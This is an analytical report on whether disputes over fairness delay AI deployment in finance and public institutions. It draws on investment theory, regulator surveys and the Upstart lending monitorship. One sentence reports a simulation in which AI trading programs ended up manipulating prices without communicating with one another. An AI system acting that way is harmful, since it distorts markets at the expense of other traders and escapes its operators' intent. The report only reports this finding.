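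*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 cases, including the Arkansas one, in which critics called on an organisation to give up an algorithm. In 24 of them the organisation did so, sometimes within hours of the discovery of harm and sometimes after years. Typically, someone notices harm, critics gather evidence and publicise it, the owner responds, often by ignoring or discrediting them, and a decision follows. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 in 40 is not an estimate of how often campaigns usually succeed. Most of the abandoned systems were already in use, so these campaigns more often end a deployment than delay one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some owners also had unstated reasons for withdrawing a system, such as poor financial projections.

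Campaigns can also affect firms that nobody has targeted. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes an experiment in which people likely to make decisions about adopting AI considered a hiring case and a lending case. Those who read an argument that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to recommend human review, and expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. This happened even when the AI produced smaller gaps between groups than the human process it would replace, so in those cases the argument worked against the goal of reducing bias.

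Staff can stop a system by ignoring it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and identified the consequences for the professional as one factor in whether they consult AI tools. A caseworker may have to answer for following a bad score, but seldom for ignoring a good one. Johnson and colleagues point to social workers who override a call-screening tool's scores, partly to reduce disparities in outcomes. A survey would count such a tool as deployed, although it has little influence over the decision.

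### Why waiting can pay

Whether a firm should wait for a clear rule is an investment problem, and economists have a theory of it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) starts from the observation that, with most investments, a firm cannot get its money back but can delay spending until it knows more. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the theory at book length. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn something first, so it can make sense to postpone a project even when it is worth more than it costs.

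Suppose an AI system costs 100. It is worth 160 if the rule turns out to be permissive and 60 if it turns out to be strict, and the two are equally likely. The firm discounts next year's money by 10%.

Invest now: 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 10

Wait a year for a settled rule: 0.5 × (160 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 27

The firm that waits invests only if the rule is permissive. Waiting delays its gain of 60 by a year, but avoids a loss of 40 if the rule is strict.

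Now let q be the chance that the authorities settle the rule within the year. If they don't, the firm faces the same gamble again, which is worth 10 next year or about 9.1 today. Waiting is then worth 27.3q + 9.1(1 − q), which exceeds 10 when q is above 5%.

Even a small chance that the disagreement will be settled is therefore enough to make this firm wait. If there is no chance, the firm invests immediately, because it would face the same risk later. The announcement of a coming rule may delay more projects than a disagreement that everyone expects to last for decades.

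Settling the dispute also doesn't guarantee deployment. If 100 firms each faced this choice in a different state, all 100 would invest under an endless dispute, but only about 50 would invest after a quick settlement. The others would drop the project after learning that their state had chosen the strict rule. By the definition of a bottleneck, the disagreement was holding back only the roughly 50 firms that would invest after a settlement.

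An endless dispute can still block a project if investing would lose money on average. If the strict rule made the system worth only 20, investing now would lose an average of 10, so the firm would hold off for as long as the dispute lasted.

| Version of the example | Invest now | Wait one year for a certain settlement | Waiting wins if q exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10 | 27 | 5% |
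| The strict rule makes the system worth 20 | −10 | 27 | 0% |
| A settled rule has a one-in-four chance of reversal | 10 | 16 | 13% |
| Each year of waiting costs 10 in customers lost to rivals | 10 | 18 | 55% |

### Where the model misleads

The simple example treats a settled rule as permanent, but American rules on AI and discrimination are not. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that Colorado replaced its general AI law in May 2026, before the old one had taken effect. If a settled rule has a one-in-four chance of reversal soon after the firm invests, a permissive rule makes the system worth 135 rather than 160, and waiting for it yields 16. Once the chance of reversal passes 38%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if a settlement is certain to arrive. Firms may then invest early because they don't trust any rule to last, even a lenient one.

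The example also leaves out rivals. According to the law firm Reed Smith, American businesses weigh the risk of innovating too slowly against the risk of relying on a system that a later law makes illegal. If every year of waiting costs the firm 10 in lost customers, it should wait only when it thinks a settlement within the year is more likely than not. But moving first can also bring delays. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites earlier research on medical technology, which found that the firm with the first device of a new type spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the firms that follow. That delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance.

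A firm can pilot an AI system instead of deploying it or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the choice among these three options while the technology keeps improving. A pilot can show whether a tool works and suits the staff. It can't show what a court will count as unfair, though it may let the firm move faster once a court has decided. A large number of pilots could therefore result from a dispute over values or from ordinary doubts about the technology.

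### What studies of investment have found

In 2016 the economists Gulen and Ion found that corporate investment in general tends to fall when uncertainty about policy rises. In a literature review for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Brennen found mixed evidence on whether regulation itself reduces innovation, but stronger evidence that uncertainty about the rules does, especially among smaller firms. They warn that a 2025 executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws could add to the uncertainty, because it set up a task force to challenge those laws.

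There is less evidence about AI in particular. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, studied the scattered AI laws of American states and cities. According to Gies Business' summary of their results, *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025), the laws reduced innovation, largely because they were inconsistent and uncertain. They also lowered shareholders' risk, because firms responded by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI.

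*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) builds a measure from financial news about AI policy and finds that firms whose share prices move most closely with it invest at higher rates, after allowing for industry and other traits. If good news on this measure means clearer rules, the firms that invest more may also be the most sensitive to clarity. This is consistent with the view that clarity matters, but a correlation across firms cannot show that clearer rules led any of them to invest more.

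Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it took effect on a known date in 2018. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared venture funding of European start-ups by American and European investors. The amount Americans invested in EU deals fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year, while investment by Europeans showed no statistically significant decline, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Ventures that depended on data lost the most, and the American pullback later eased. This pattern is consistent with investors waiting to see how the law would work, but also with high compliance costs that fell with practice, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

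Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared patent applications in core AI technologies in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, with the average for 2016 to 2020. Applications rose 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States, the opposite of what one might expect if regulation stifled innovation. Among higher-quality patents, which involved applicants or inventors in several countries, the increases were 126.7% in the EU and 104.9% in the United States.

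This is weak evidence that the proposal did no harm, and weaker still that it helped. The comparison covers only one year after the proposal, and firms may have begun the inventions well before it. To estimate what would have happened without the Act, the researchers also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mixture of other countries that matched the EU's earlier record. The EU's share of AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than the mixture's, but gaps this large were common when they ran the same test on countries without such a law (p = 0.58). The EU was also subsidising chips and digital research in those years, which may have raised its share. Patents also record inventions, not their use, so a European bank could file many AI patents and still not let a model refuse a loan.

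Much of the uncertainty about AI is not about rules. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2026 study in which firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. The study interprets this as firms waiting to learn more. Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index from newspaper coverage and used a statistical method to separate uncertainty about AI from good or bad news about it. Unexpected rises in uncertainty lowered share prices, hours worked and wages. Both results fit the theory, but firms would act the same way whether they were waiting for better models or clearer laws.

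Firms often blame the law for their delays. According to Legal IT Insider's *Dentons report*, the law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East and concluded that unclear and changing rules were leading them to put off AI. Dentons sells advice on such rules, and the leaders were explaining their own delays, so the survey is better evidence of what they believe than of what held them back.

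### Ways round a dispute

A firm that doesn't want to wait can keep a person as the formal decision-maker. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, argue that adding a human reviewer might take a system outside the EU's AI Act, although people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and the risk of harm may be just as great. If the reviewer accepts 98 of every 100 recommendations, the software is in effect making nearly all the decisions, but the firm can truthfully report that the software only advises.

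A firm can also drop the contested input. If a lender removes postcodes from its model, it meets the objection of people who don't want applicants judged by where they live. The change does less for people who object to the gap in approvals between groups, because income and savings may carry much of the same information. The model also loses some accuracy, so this is more a compromise than a solution.

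A firm that builds its own system can't recover the cost if the rule turns out to be strict, but one that rents from a vendor can cancel. In the example, a firm that could recover its full 100 would gain 30 on average by investing now and 27 by waiting, so it would have no reason to wait. The vendor can also supply test results for the firm's compliance files. But the firm usually still has to answer for its own decisions, and it may know little about how the system reaches them.

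The firm can also limit AI to uses nobody objects to, such as checking payments for fraud or sorting documents. Disagreements about values would produce this pattern, but firms might also choose these uses because they are often easier and cheaper.

### When an unsettled dispute speeds deployment

In the investment example, the strict rule reduces the system's value only if someone enforces it. If the chance of enforcement under a strict but vague rule is 30%, the system is worth 0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 60 = 130, which is more than it costs. The firm would invest under either rule, so it has no reason to wait to learn which one will apply. In this example, the same is true whenever the chance of enforcement is below 60%.

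Vague rules are hard to enforce because an official has to show that a firm broke them. Guha and colleagues warn that rules which ignore what firms can feasibly do may end up being only for show. Measures of fairness can conflict, so if the law doesn't say which one counts, a vendor can publish the one that its tool passes. The public sees a successful audit, and a regulator who prefers another measure has nothing in the law to cite. Enforcement is also difficult where firms decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, as employers largely do under New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

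This effect is strongest where a firm may use a system until someone stops it, as most American employers can. It is weaker in banking, where supervisors can question a model without first proving a violation. It disappears where an institution needs permission in advance. A rule that nobody can apply doesn't help a police department that needs a council's approval, because the council can decline to vote.

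## What do institutions say holds them back?

When regulators and statistical offices ask firms what slows their use of AI, firms mostly name skills shortages, security and data protection, and name ethics much less often. Firms know their own projects, so their answers are useful evidence. But most surveys measure whether a firm uses AI, not how much it lets AI decide, and a manager whose project stalled over fairness may well give "legal uncertainty" as the reason.

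### What British financial firms let AI agents do

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of British finance on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers replied, and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had already deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

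The regulators also asked how much freedom the agents had. Firms could report more than one level.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with a person approving certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is two firms. The firms are not a random sample of British finance, and even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 7%.

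Most of the agents write code or help with office work. About 16% of firms used them to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned deployments. But even counting plans for the coming year, the share was at most 9% each for executing trades, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers.

These three activities allow a rough comparison of contested and uncontested uses within the same institutions. Approving an outcome for a customer can start an argument about fairness, while sending a payment seldom does. Firms are keeping AI agents away from both, probably for a common reason such as fear of errors or fraud. In trading they have other reasons too. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without ever communicating with one another.

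The comparison is rough because 9% is only an upper limit. If 9% of firms planned to let agents start payments and 1% planned to let them approve customers, the contested use would be lagging after all. Banks that use an ordinary scoring model, rather than an agent, to approve or refuse applicants automatically would also not count towards the 2%.

The 2024 edition of the survey covered AI systems of every kind, and 2% of them made decisions with full autonomy. The Bank of England counted systems in 2024 but firms in 2026, so the two results don't show that nothing changed in between. When systems are counted, a bank with 50 of them has 50 times the weight of a firm with one. The median firm in 2024 had nine, while the medians for large British and large international banks were 39 and 49. Of the systems in the 2024 survey, 55% had some degree of automated decision-making, which is a much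 better indication of how often software influences a decision.

### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of British financial firms that use AI run from 21% to 99%. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites 21% of firms in finance and real estate, from an early 2025 survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and around 75%, from the Bank of England and the FCA. The 99% figure comes from a survey by Finastra, which supplies software to the industry, and is reported in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a worldwide survey of financial institutions and authorities. According to Retail Banker International, it found that more than 80% of financial firms use AI to some extent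 and 52% are experimenting with agents.

| Survey | Firms covered | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSIT, early 2025, cited by the UK government | UK finance and real estate, small firms included | 21% |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 regulated UK firms | 75% |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026, cited by DIGIT | 196 regulated UK firms | 86% |
| Cambridge, 2026, cited by Retail Banker International | Financial firms worldwide | Over 80% |
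| Finastra, 2026, cited by Computer Weekly | UK financial services firms | 99% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from firm size. Across the economy, DSIT found that large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI, and a count of firms gives a two-person mortgage broker the same weight as a national bank. Suppose a sector has 900 small firms, of which 15% use AI, and 100 large ones, of which 75% do. Then 135 small firms and 75 large ones use it, or 21% of all firms. But if the large firms serve four-fifths of the customers, 63% of customers deal with a firm that uses AI, and that percentage matters more to someone applying for a loan.

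Firms that use AI may also be more willing to answer a regulator's questions about it. The Bank and the FCA warn that differences in the respondents and questions limit comparisons between the figures for 2022 (58%), 2024 (75%) and 2026 (86%). The share has almost certainly risen, but part of the increase may come from the change in respondents.

Firms that use AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A gain that small gives a firm little reason to take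 on a legal fight, so a weak business case may stop some projects before anyone argues about fairness.

Questions about obstacles have the same weakness as questions about use. Surveys of the whole economy tend to understate the obstacles to using AI for consequential decisions, because few of the firms that answer have tried to automate one. In a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 41% of businesses reported no barriers to adopting AI, but many of these already use it in shallow ways (The Next Web, 2026). A shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails has no reason to worry about disparate impact, though it might if it used the chatbot to choose among job applicants.

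### Which constraints do they rank highest?

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked 118 firms, 50 of them British banks, how much various factors constrained their use of AI. The table gives the percentages for the three leading regulatory constraints and the three leading non-regulatory ones. The Consumer Duty is the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

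| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, security and robustness of the AI | 19 | 32 | 30 | 81 |
| Too little talent or access to skills | 25 | 32 | 24 | 81 |
| Transparency and explainability | 16 | 38 | 25 | 79 |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23 | 29 | 10 | 62 |
| Resilience, cybersecurity and third-party rules | 12 | 22 | 17 | 51 |
| Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5 | 21 | 23 | 49 |

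The Bank of England ranked safety first and skills second among non-regulatory constraints, but the percentages do not really support that order. Equal numbers of firms named safety and skills, and more firms called skills a large constraint, so skills come out level or ahead as long as a large constraint counts for at least as much as a small one. Data protection is well behind on the total but close to the top if only large constraints count. Press summaries of such surveys usually give the ranking without the method, so a claim that one obstacle is "the biggest" may depend on an unstated choice of method.

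Explainability is the most ambiguous item in the table. A bank may want to understand a model to catch errors, which is a technical matter. It may also believe it owes a refused customer a reason, and people disagree about how much accuracy to give up to provide one. The firms were not asked which they meant.

In the 2026 survey, firms again named security and opacity as constraints, at least on using systems bought from outside suppliers. Of the firms that replied, 40% named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using these systems, and 34% named limited transparency. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. About 81% of firms rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). A bank that can't see inside a supplier's model will struggle to test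 it for anything, including bias.

Firms' internal supervision of AI is also incomplete. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only about half monitored their systems continuously, tested them for leaks or reviewed them periodically. A firm that doesn't monitor its systems has good reason not to let them decide alone, whatever its view of fairness.

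Two findings from 2024 suggest that fairness does take up some of these firms' effort. The firms placed biased or unrepresentative data among their five greatest current risks from AI, and 34% had adopted AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, more than for any other part of data management. For data privacy and security, 19% had done so, because most firms relied on their existing procedures. If institutions spend money where the binding constraint lies, as the Growth Lab's approach assumes, these findings favour the values explanation, but only slightly, since a written practice may cost very little and need not delay anything.

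### How many firms cite ethics?

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, lets businesses cite "ethical considerations" as a reason for not using AI. In its 2025 data, 70.31% of firms that had considered AI cited a lack of expertise, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences and 52.72% cited data protection. Press reports give a figure of 3.45% for ethics, which makes ethics look like a minor obstacle.

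The 3.45% appears to be a share of all enterprises, including those that already use AI and those that never considered it. The other figures, such as the 70.31%, are shares of the small minority that considered AI and held back. To compare them, one has to divide 3.45% by that minority's share of all enterprises. If one enterprise in ten considered AI and held back, the comparable figure is about 35%. If one in five did, it is about 17%. Either figure would put ethics well behind expertise and legal doubt, but would be several times the number in the press.

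Firms that use AI but have limited its use because of a dispute matter most here, but neither denominator includes them. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud but dropped a contested lending model counts as a user, so surveyors don't ask it why it dropped the model.

It is also hard to know what respondents meant by "ethics". A publisher may have been thinking of the artists whose work trained the model, and a manufacturer may have been thinking of jobs on its assembly line. Some respondents may have ticked the box to avoid admitting that they didn't know where to start, while others may have chosen "legal" instead because it sounds more businesslike.

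British data have similar limits. In the first round of DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey from early 2025, the most common barrier was a shortage of skills, named by six in ten businesses, ahead of cost, unclear regulation and ethical concerns. Nasstar, an IT services company with an interest in the subject, reports this ranking in *The AI skills gap uncovered*. Only 16% of the businesses used AI and 80% had no active plans to, so most of the businesses describing barriers were not trying to adopt it.

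The second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April and 50 longer conversations. The department asked about human oversight as well as adoption, so the survey is more relevant to decision authority than a count of users would be. But the department designed it to represent British business as a whole. The seven organisations it describes in detail are a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer, a design agency, a play charity, an event venue and an arts organisation. They all make hiring decisions, but none makes decisions about credit, insurance or people's liberty.

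### What does "legal uncertainty" contain?

More than half of the firms in Eurostat's group cited unclear legal consequences, a category too broad to separate disputes over values from other legal questions. Some firms may have been held back by a dispute over values that a legislature left unresolved. Others may have been unsure who owns a text that a machine wrote, or who pays when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price.

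The 2024 British survey is more useful because firms said whether a rule was burdensome or unclear. An unclear rule may be the result of a disagreement that its drafters avoided, whereas a firm that understands a rule but finds it burdensome is objecting to the expense.

Firms complained more often that rules were burdensome than that they were unclear. Data protection rules were called a high burden by 33% of firms. Of the listed rules, the Consumer Duty is the closest to disputes over fair treatment, and 23% of firms complained that it was a burden and 13% that it was unclear. The most common complaint about clarity, at 18%, concerned intellectual property, which has little to do with who gets a loan.

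About one firm in eight found the Consumer Duty unclear. Even if all of them were stuck on what counts as fair, that is far fewer than the 57% that called skills a medium or large constraint. One in eight is a rough upper limit for this rule alone, not for all disputes over values. Such disputes may also lie behind some firms' concerns about data protection, because in 2024 British law also restricted decisions made solely by software. Similarly, a bank that calls the Consumer Duty a burden may be complaining about the paperwork, or it may disagree with the FCA about what a bank owes its customers.

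The answers also don't show which obstacle is the bottleneck. Firms could tick several boxes, and in Eurostat's data at least 24% of the firms that had considered AI must have cited both expertise and legal consequences, since the two shares add up to 124%. If either obstacle alone was enough to stop these firms, hiring a data scientist would not have led them to use AI. The two obstacles may be linked, because a vague rule takes more expertise to follow than a precise one. An analyst can check a model against a ratio of 0.80 in an afternoon, but checking whether it is "unfair" takes a lawyer, a statistician and a senior manager who can accept the risk that both are wrong.

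A better survey would ask firms about a specific system they delayed or dropped, and what would have been enough for them to release it. This would also separate systems that only give advice from those that make decisions.

### What firms told the Bank of England in person

In late 2025 the Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables to find out what constrains firms' adoption of AI. One was for the largest international banks, one for insurers, and one for newer "challenger" banks and larger banks focused on Britain. Participants could explain their answers more fully than in a tick-box survey.

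Participants described caution in the "second line", the risk and compliance staff who check the work of the teams that build and use a system. This caution may delay AI projects. Participants disagreed about whether it was excessive, and gave two possible reasons for it. Few people understand the technology well enough to approve it, and firms want to be able to demonstrate fully that they meet supervisors' expectations. The second reason concerns the general problem of how to validate a model that nobody can fully explain. The validator who can't certify a model as fair until someone defines "fair" has a similar but more specific problem.

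Banks have traditionally validated a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs. Several participants said that this approach would stop working as generative AI and agents spread, and that firms should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Banks that make this change will no longer be held back by the need to understand a model's workings, but they may have trouble deciding which results count as good, which they must do before they can approve an opaque model on its results. This is fairly easy for a fraud filter, but for a lending model it means choosing a measure of fairness and a threshold, which a validator who checked only the model's workings could leave to others.

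Participants also described more routine obstacles. Suppliers did not understand the rules that regulated firms must follow, so contracts took a long time to negotiate. Data protection law sometimes required a formal impact assessment before a project could go ahead. Some countries' rules about where data must be kept could stop a firm from using the same system everywhere.

Differences between British, American and European rules raised costs and slowed adoption. These differences may reflect different values or merely different drafting, and the participants did not say which. A bank that operates only in Britain has little reason to care about them, and in the 2024 survey only 5% of firms complained that British data protection rules were out of line with international ones.

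The Bank of England's summary does not list fairness, bias or discrimination among the obstacles. This is surprising for insurance, where pricing each customer individually is controversial. Insurers said that AI could do little to tailor products in some areas because they had too little data. They may hear from a customer only at renewal or after an accident, whereas banks see their customers' transactions. Because insurers lacked the data to tailor those products, a dispute over fair pricing could not yet have been the main obstacle, at least in those areas.

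The silence is weak evidence, for two reasons. First, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises these firms, is responsible for their safety and soundness. The FCA, which is responsible for how they treat customers, only observed. Second, firms were speaking in front of their supervisors, even though the summary does not attribute remarks to anyone. A bank that had shelved a lending model because it might discriminate would have had little to gain by mentioning it.

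Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the same broad support for the existing approach, and adds that separate sessions with chief risk officers covered topics including explainability, data quality and monitoring. Firms waiting for a regulator to settle a disputed rule might be expected to ask it to do so. These firms mostly did not, which counts against the idea that unsettled values were holding up their projects. But they may also have feared an unfavourable rule, or valued the freedom that broad principles leave them.

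Some participants wanted regulators to share examples of good and bad practice instead. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) offers such examples, drawn from its supervision and from firms' tests. Examples can reassure a nervous risk officer without committing the regulator to a number, so they help most where a firm's difficulty is practical and less where reasonable people disagree about what the number should be.

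Regulators may not be ready to go much further. Retail Banker International reports that 48% of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey were still exploring AI or not engaged with it at all. That figure covers the authorities' own use of AI, and an authority can write a good rule about a tool it doesn't use. But an authority with little experience of these systems will find it harder to judge a lender's claims about accuracy, and a dispute about facts can then drag on as if it were about values.

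### What professionals say in interviews

Yu and Talwalkar interviewed professionals to learn when decision-makers choose to consult an AI tool, whereas the surveys asked whether employers had bought one. Yu and Talwalkar identified four kinds of factor: the person's own background, how they see the AI, what using it could mean for them, and what it could mean for other people affected by the decision.

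Skills and doubts about the technology fit into the first two, and a survey of firms can capture them reasonably well. The other two have no obvious place on a form that lists cost, expertise and data protection. A lawyer might avoid a tool because she believes a client deserves a person's full attention, and a caseworker might avoid one because he thinks its scores are unfair to the families it rates. Both object on principle, but their employers, asked about barriers, might report that staff need training.

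Interviews can show that a reason exists but not how common it is, and people may cite a principle when they really just dislike new software. Yu and Talwalkar's interviews did not cover banking or insurance, and the findings probably don't apply well to either. A judge can read a risk score and set it aside, but a loan officer has little chance to ignore a model when the lender's system refuses the applicant before the officer sees the file. Individual professionals' reluctance is therefore likely to matter more in courts and public agencies than in consumer lending, where the institution decides whether to use the model. The surveys of financial firms do not cover courts or public agencies.

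## Have disputes over fairness slowed AI in lending?

Disputes about AI in lending usually concern which model a lender may use, because loan officers can rarely ignore the one it chooses. Outsiders can seldom follow these disputes because lenders keep their models secret. Upstart, an American company that has run an online lending platform since 2014, is an exception. From late 2020 to early 2024, it let the law firm Relman Colfax, acting as a neutral monitor, test its model and publish the findings, except for trade secrets.

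### The complaint about colleges

Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and Upstart uses the predictions to approve and price personal loans that banks and investors fund. The model's inputs include credit history and where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, and Relman Colfax took no side. After senators wrote to Upstart, it agreed to the monitorship with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation.

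Before testing began, Upstart switched its model from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that the average for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group matched the average for other colleges. People who want lenders to ignore race entirely could object to this adjustment, because it depends on a college's racial make-up.

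### A fairer version of the model

Relman Colfax found no input likely to act as a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. It tested inputs one at a time, so it could not rule out proxies that the model creates by combining them. But it found a gap in approvals, with an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants and above 0.90 for women and Hispanic applicants.

The firm then looked for a less discriminatory alternative by training many versions of the model with different inputs and settings. It rejected most of them because they lost too much accuracy or didn't narrow the gap. It closely examined two, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model, using Upstart's own measure of prediction error.

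| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Rises to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, but Relman Colfax knew that it didn't. All three models overpredicted defaults, so the real losses might have been smaller.

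Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the firm recommended a procedure for future updates. Upstart adopted nearly all of it, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search, but rejected the rule for deciding whether an alternative is accurate enough to use. Because of operating costs, it said, it also planned to use its newest search technique, in which a second model detects gaps and feeds back corrections, mainly when the ratio falls below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90 it would normally use a more traditional search.

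### Two ways to compare accuracy

Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into five parts, training the model on four and measuring its errors on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has served as the test, then averages the five results. The average is uncertain because a different set of loans would have given a slightly different figure. Relman Colfax put the standard error at 10 points and called the range of 10 points either side of the average the Uncertainty Interval. The model's average error on similar loans should fall inside this interval about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax would accept a fairer model whose average error fell within it.

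Upstart instead measures the difference between the two models on the same loans. A hypothetical example shows how the two rules can give different results.

| Test sample | Error, existing model | Error, fairer model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

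The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the fairer model's 1,005 is inside the interval of 993 to 1,007 and passes Relman Colfax's rule. But the fairer model does worse on all five samples, and the average difference is about 11 times its own standard error, so the fairer model fails Upstart's rule.

Upstart correctly calculated that the fairer model is less accurate, and the monitor correctly calculated that the loss is small compared with the variation in accuracy that Upstart already tolerates. Relman Colfax argued that a company adopting a model, knowing that the model's error may turn out 10 points higher, has implicitly accepted that level of performance.

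A weakness of that argument is that a lender can sensibly tolerate bad luck on one batch of loans, which tends to cancel out over many batches, but object to a loss that recurs on every batch. The width of the interval also depends on how the lender tests. With 15 test results instead of five, Relman Colfax's interval would shrink to about 5 points, although the firm thought this too narrow because the extra results overlap. Model 2 would pass either way, but it is odd for the accuracy a lender must give up to depend on how many tests it runs.

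The monitor's better evidence came from later loans. The monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five subsets. The test was imperfect because it covered only one quarter and the firm had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to drop. But whether a small loss in testing persists in use is a factual question that more such tests could answer.

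### How much accuracy, and at whose expense?

Even if everyone agreed that Model 2 would cost investors 3.6% of their expected profit, the parties would still have to decide whether Upstart must adopt it. Upstart earns a fee on each loan that an applicant accepts, so Model 2 would increase its immediate income, while the banks and investors would bear the direct loss. Upstart feared that they would take their money elsewhere. Its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that banking regulators had given no sign that they would accept less accurate predictions of default.

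Yet Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as the existing model. That suggests its lost accuracy mostly concerned early repayment, which costs investors interest but doesn't harm the borrower. Whether a lender may refuse a fairer model to protect that income is a question of principle as well as law. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues write in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for gaps in lending, while Relman Colfax considers it unsettled which business needs count as legitimate.

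Some other lenders tolerate larger losses of accuracy. A common rule of thumb allows a standard measure of accuracy to fall by up to 5%, because the lender wouldn't rebuild a model over a smaller drop. A bank that keeps using a model after its accuracy has slipped by 4% would struggle to justify rejecting the same loss when it would help Black applicants. Upstart replied that it faces different pressures from a traditional bank because it sells accuracy.

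The choice of model also affects borrowers. Model 4 would have approved more people who would repay, but also more who would default, and a default can damage a borrower's credit for years. Someone has to decide how many extra defaults are worth accepting for each extra loan that is repaid.

The law did not settle the matter. Under the official commentary on the federal credit rule at the time, the test was whether a fairer method could "reasonably" meet the lender's need just as well. Some courts had asked for an "equally effective" alternative, a phrase that the federal housing department rejected for housing cases in 2013. Relman Colfax knew of no ruling in a comparable case and accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

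To resolve the impasse, Upstart also proposed a programme offering lower interest rates in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Federal law permits such programmes for groups that have trouble getting credit, and this one would not have changed the model's accuracy. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it, without giving a view on its merits.

### What the impasse delayed

Upstart kept lending throughout the monitorship and updated its model while the monitor was still testing the old one. The disagreement may have delayed a fairer model, but it did not delay the use of AI. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that the unanswered question is keeping less discriminatory alternatives out of use.

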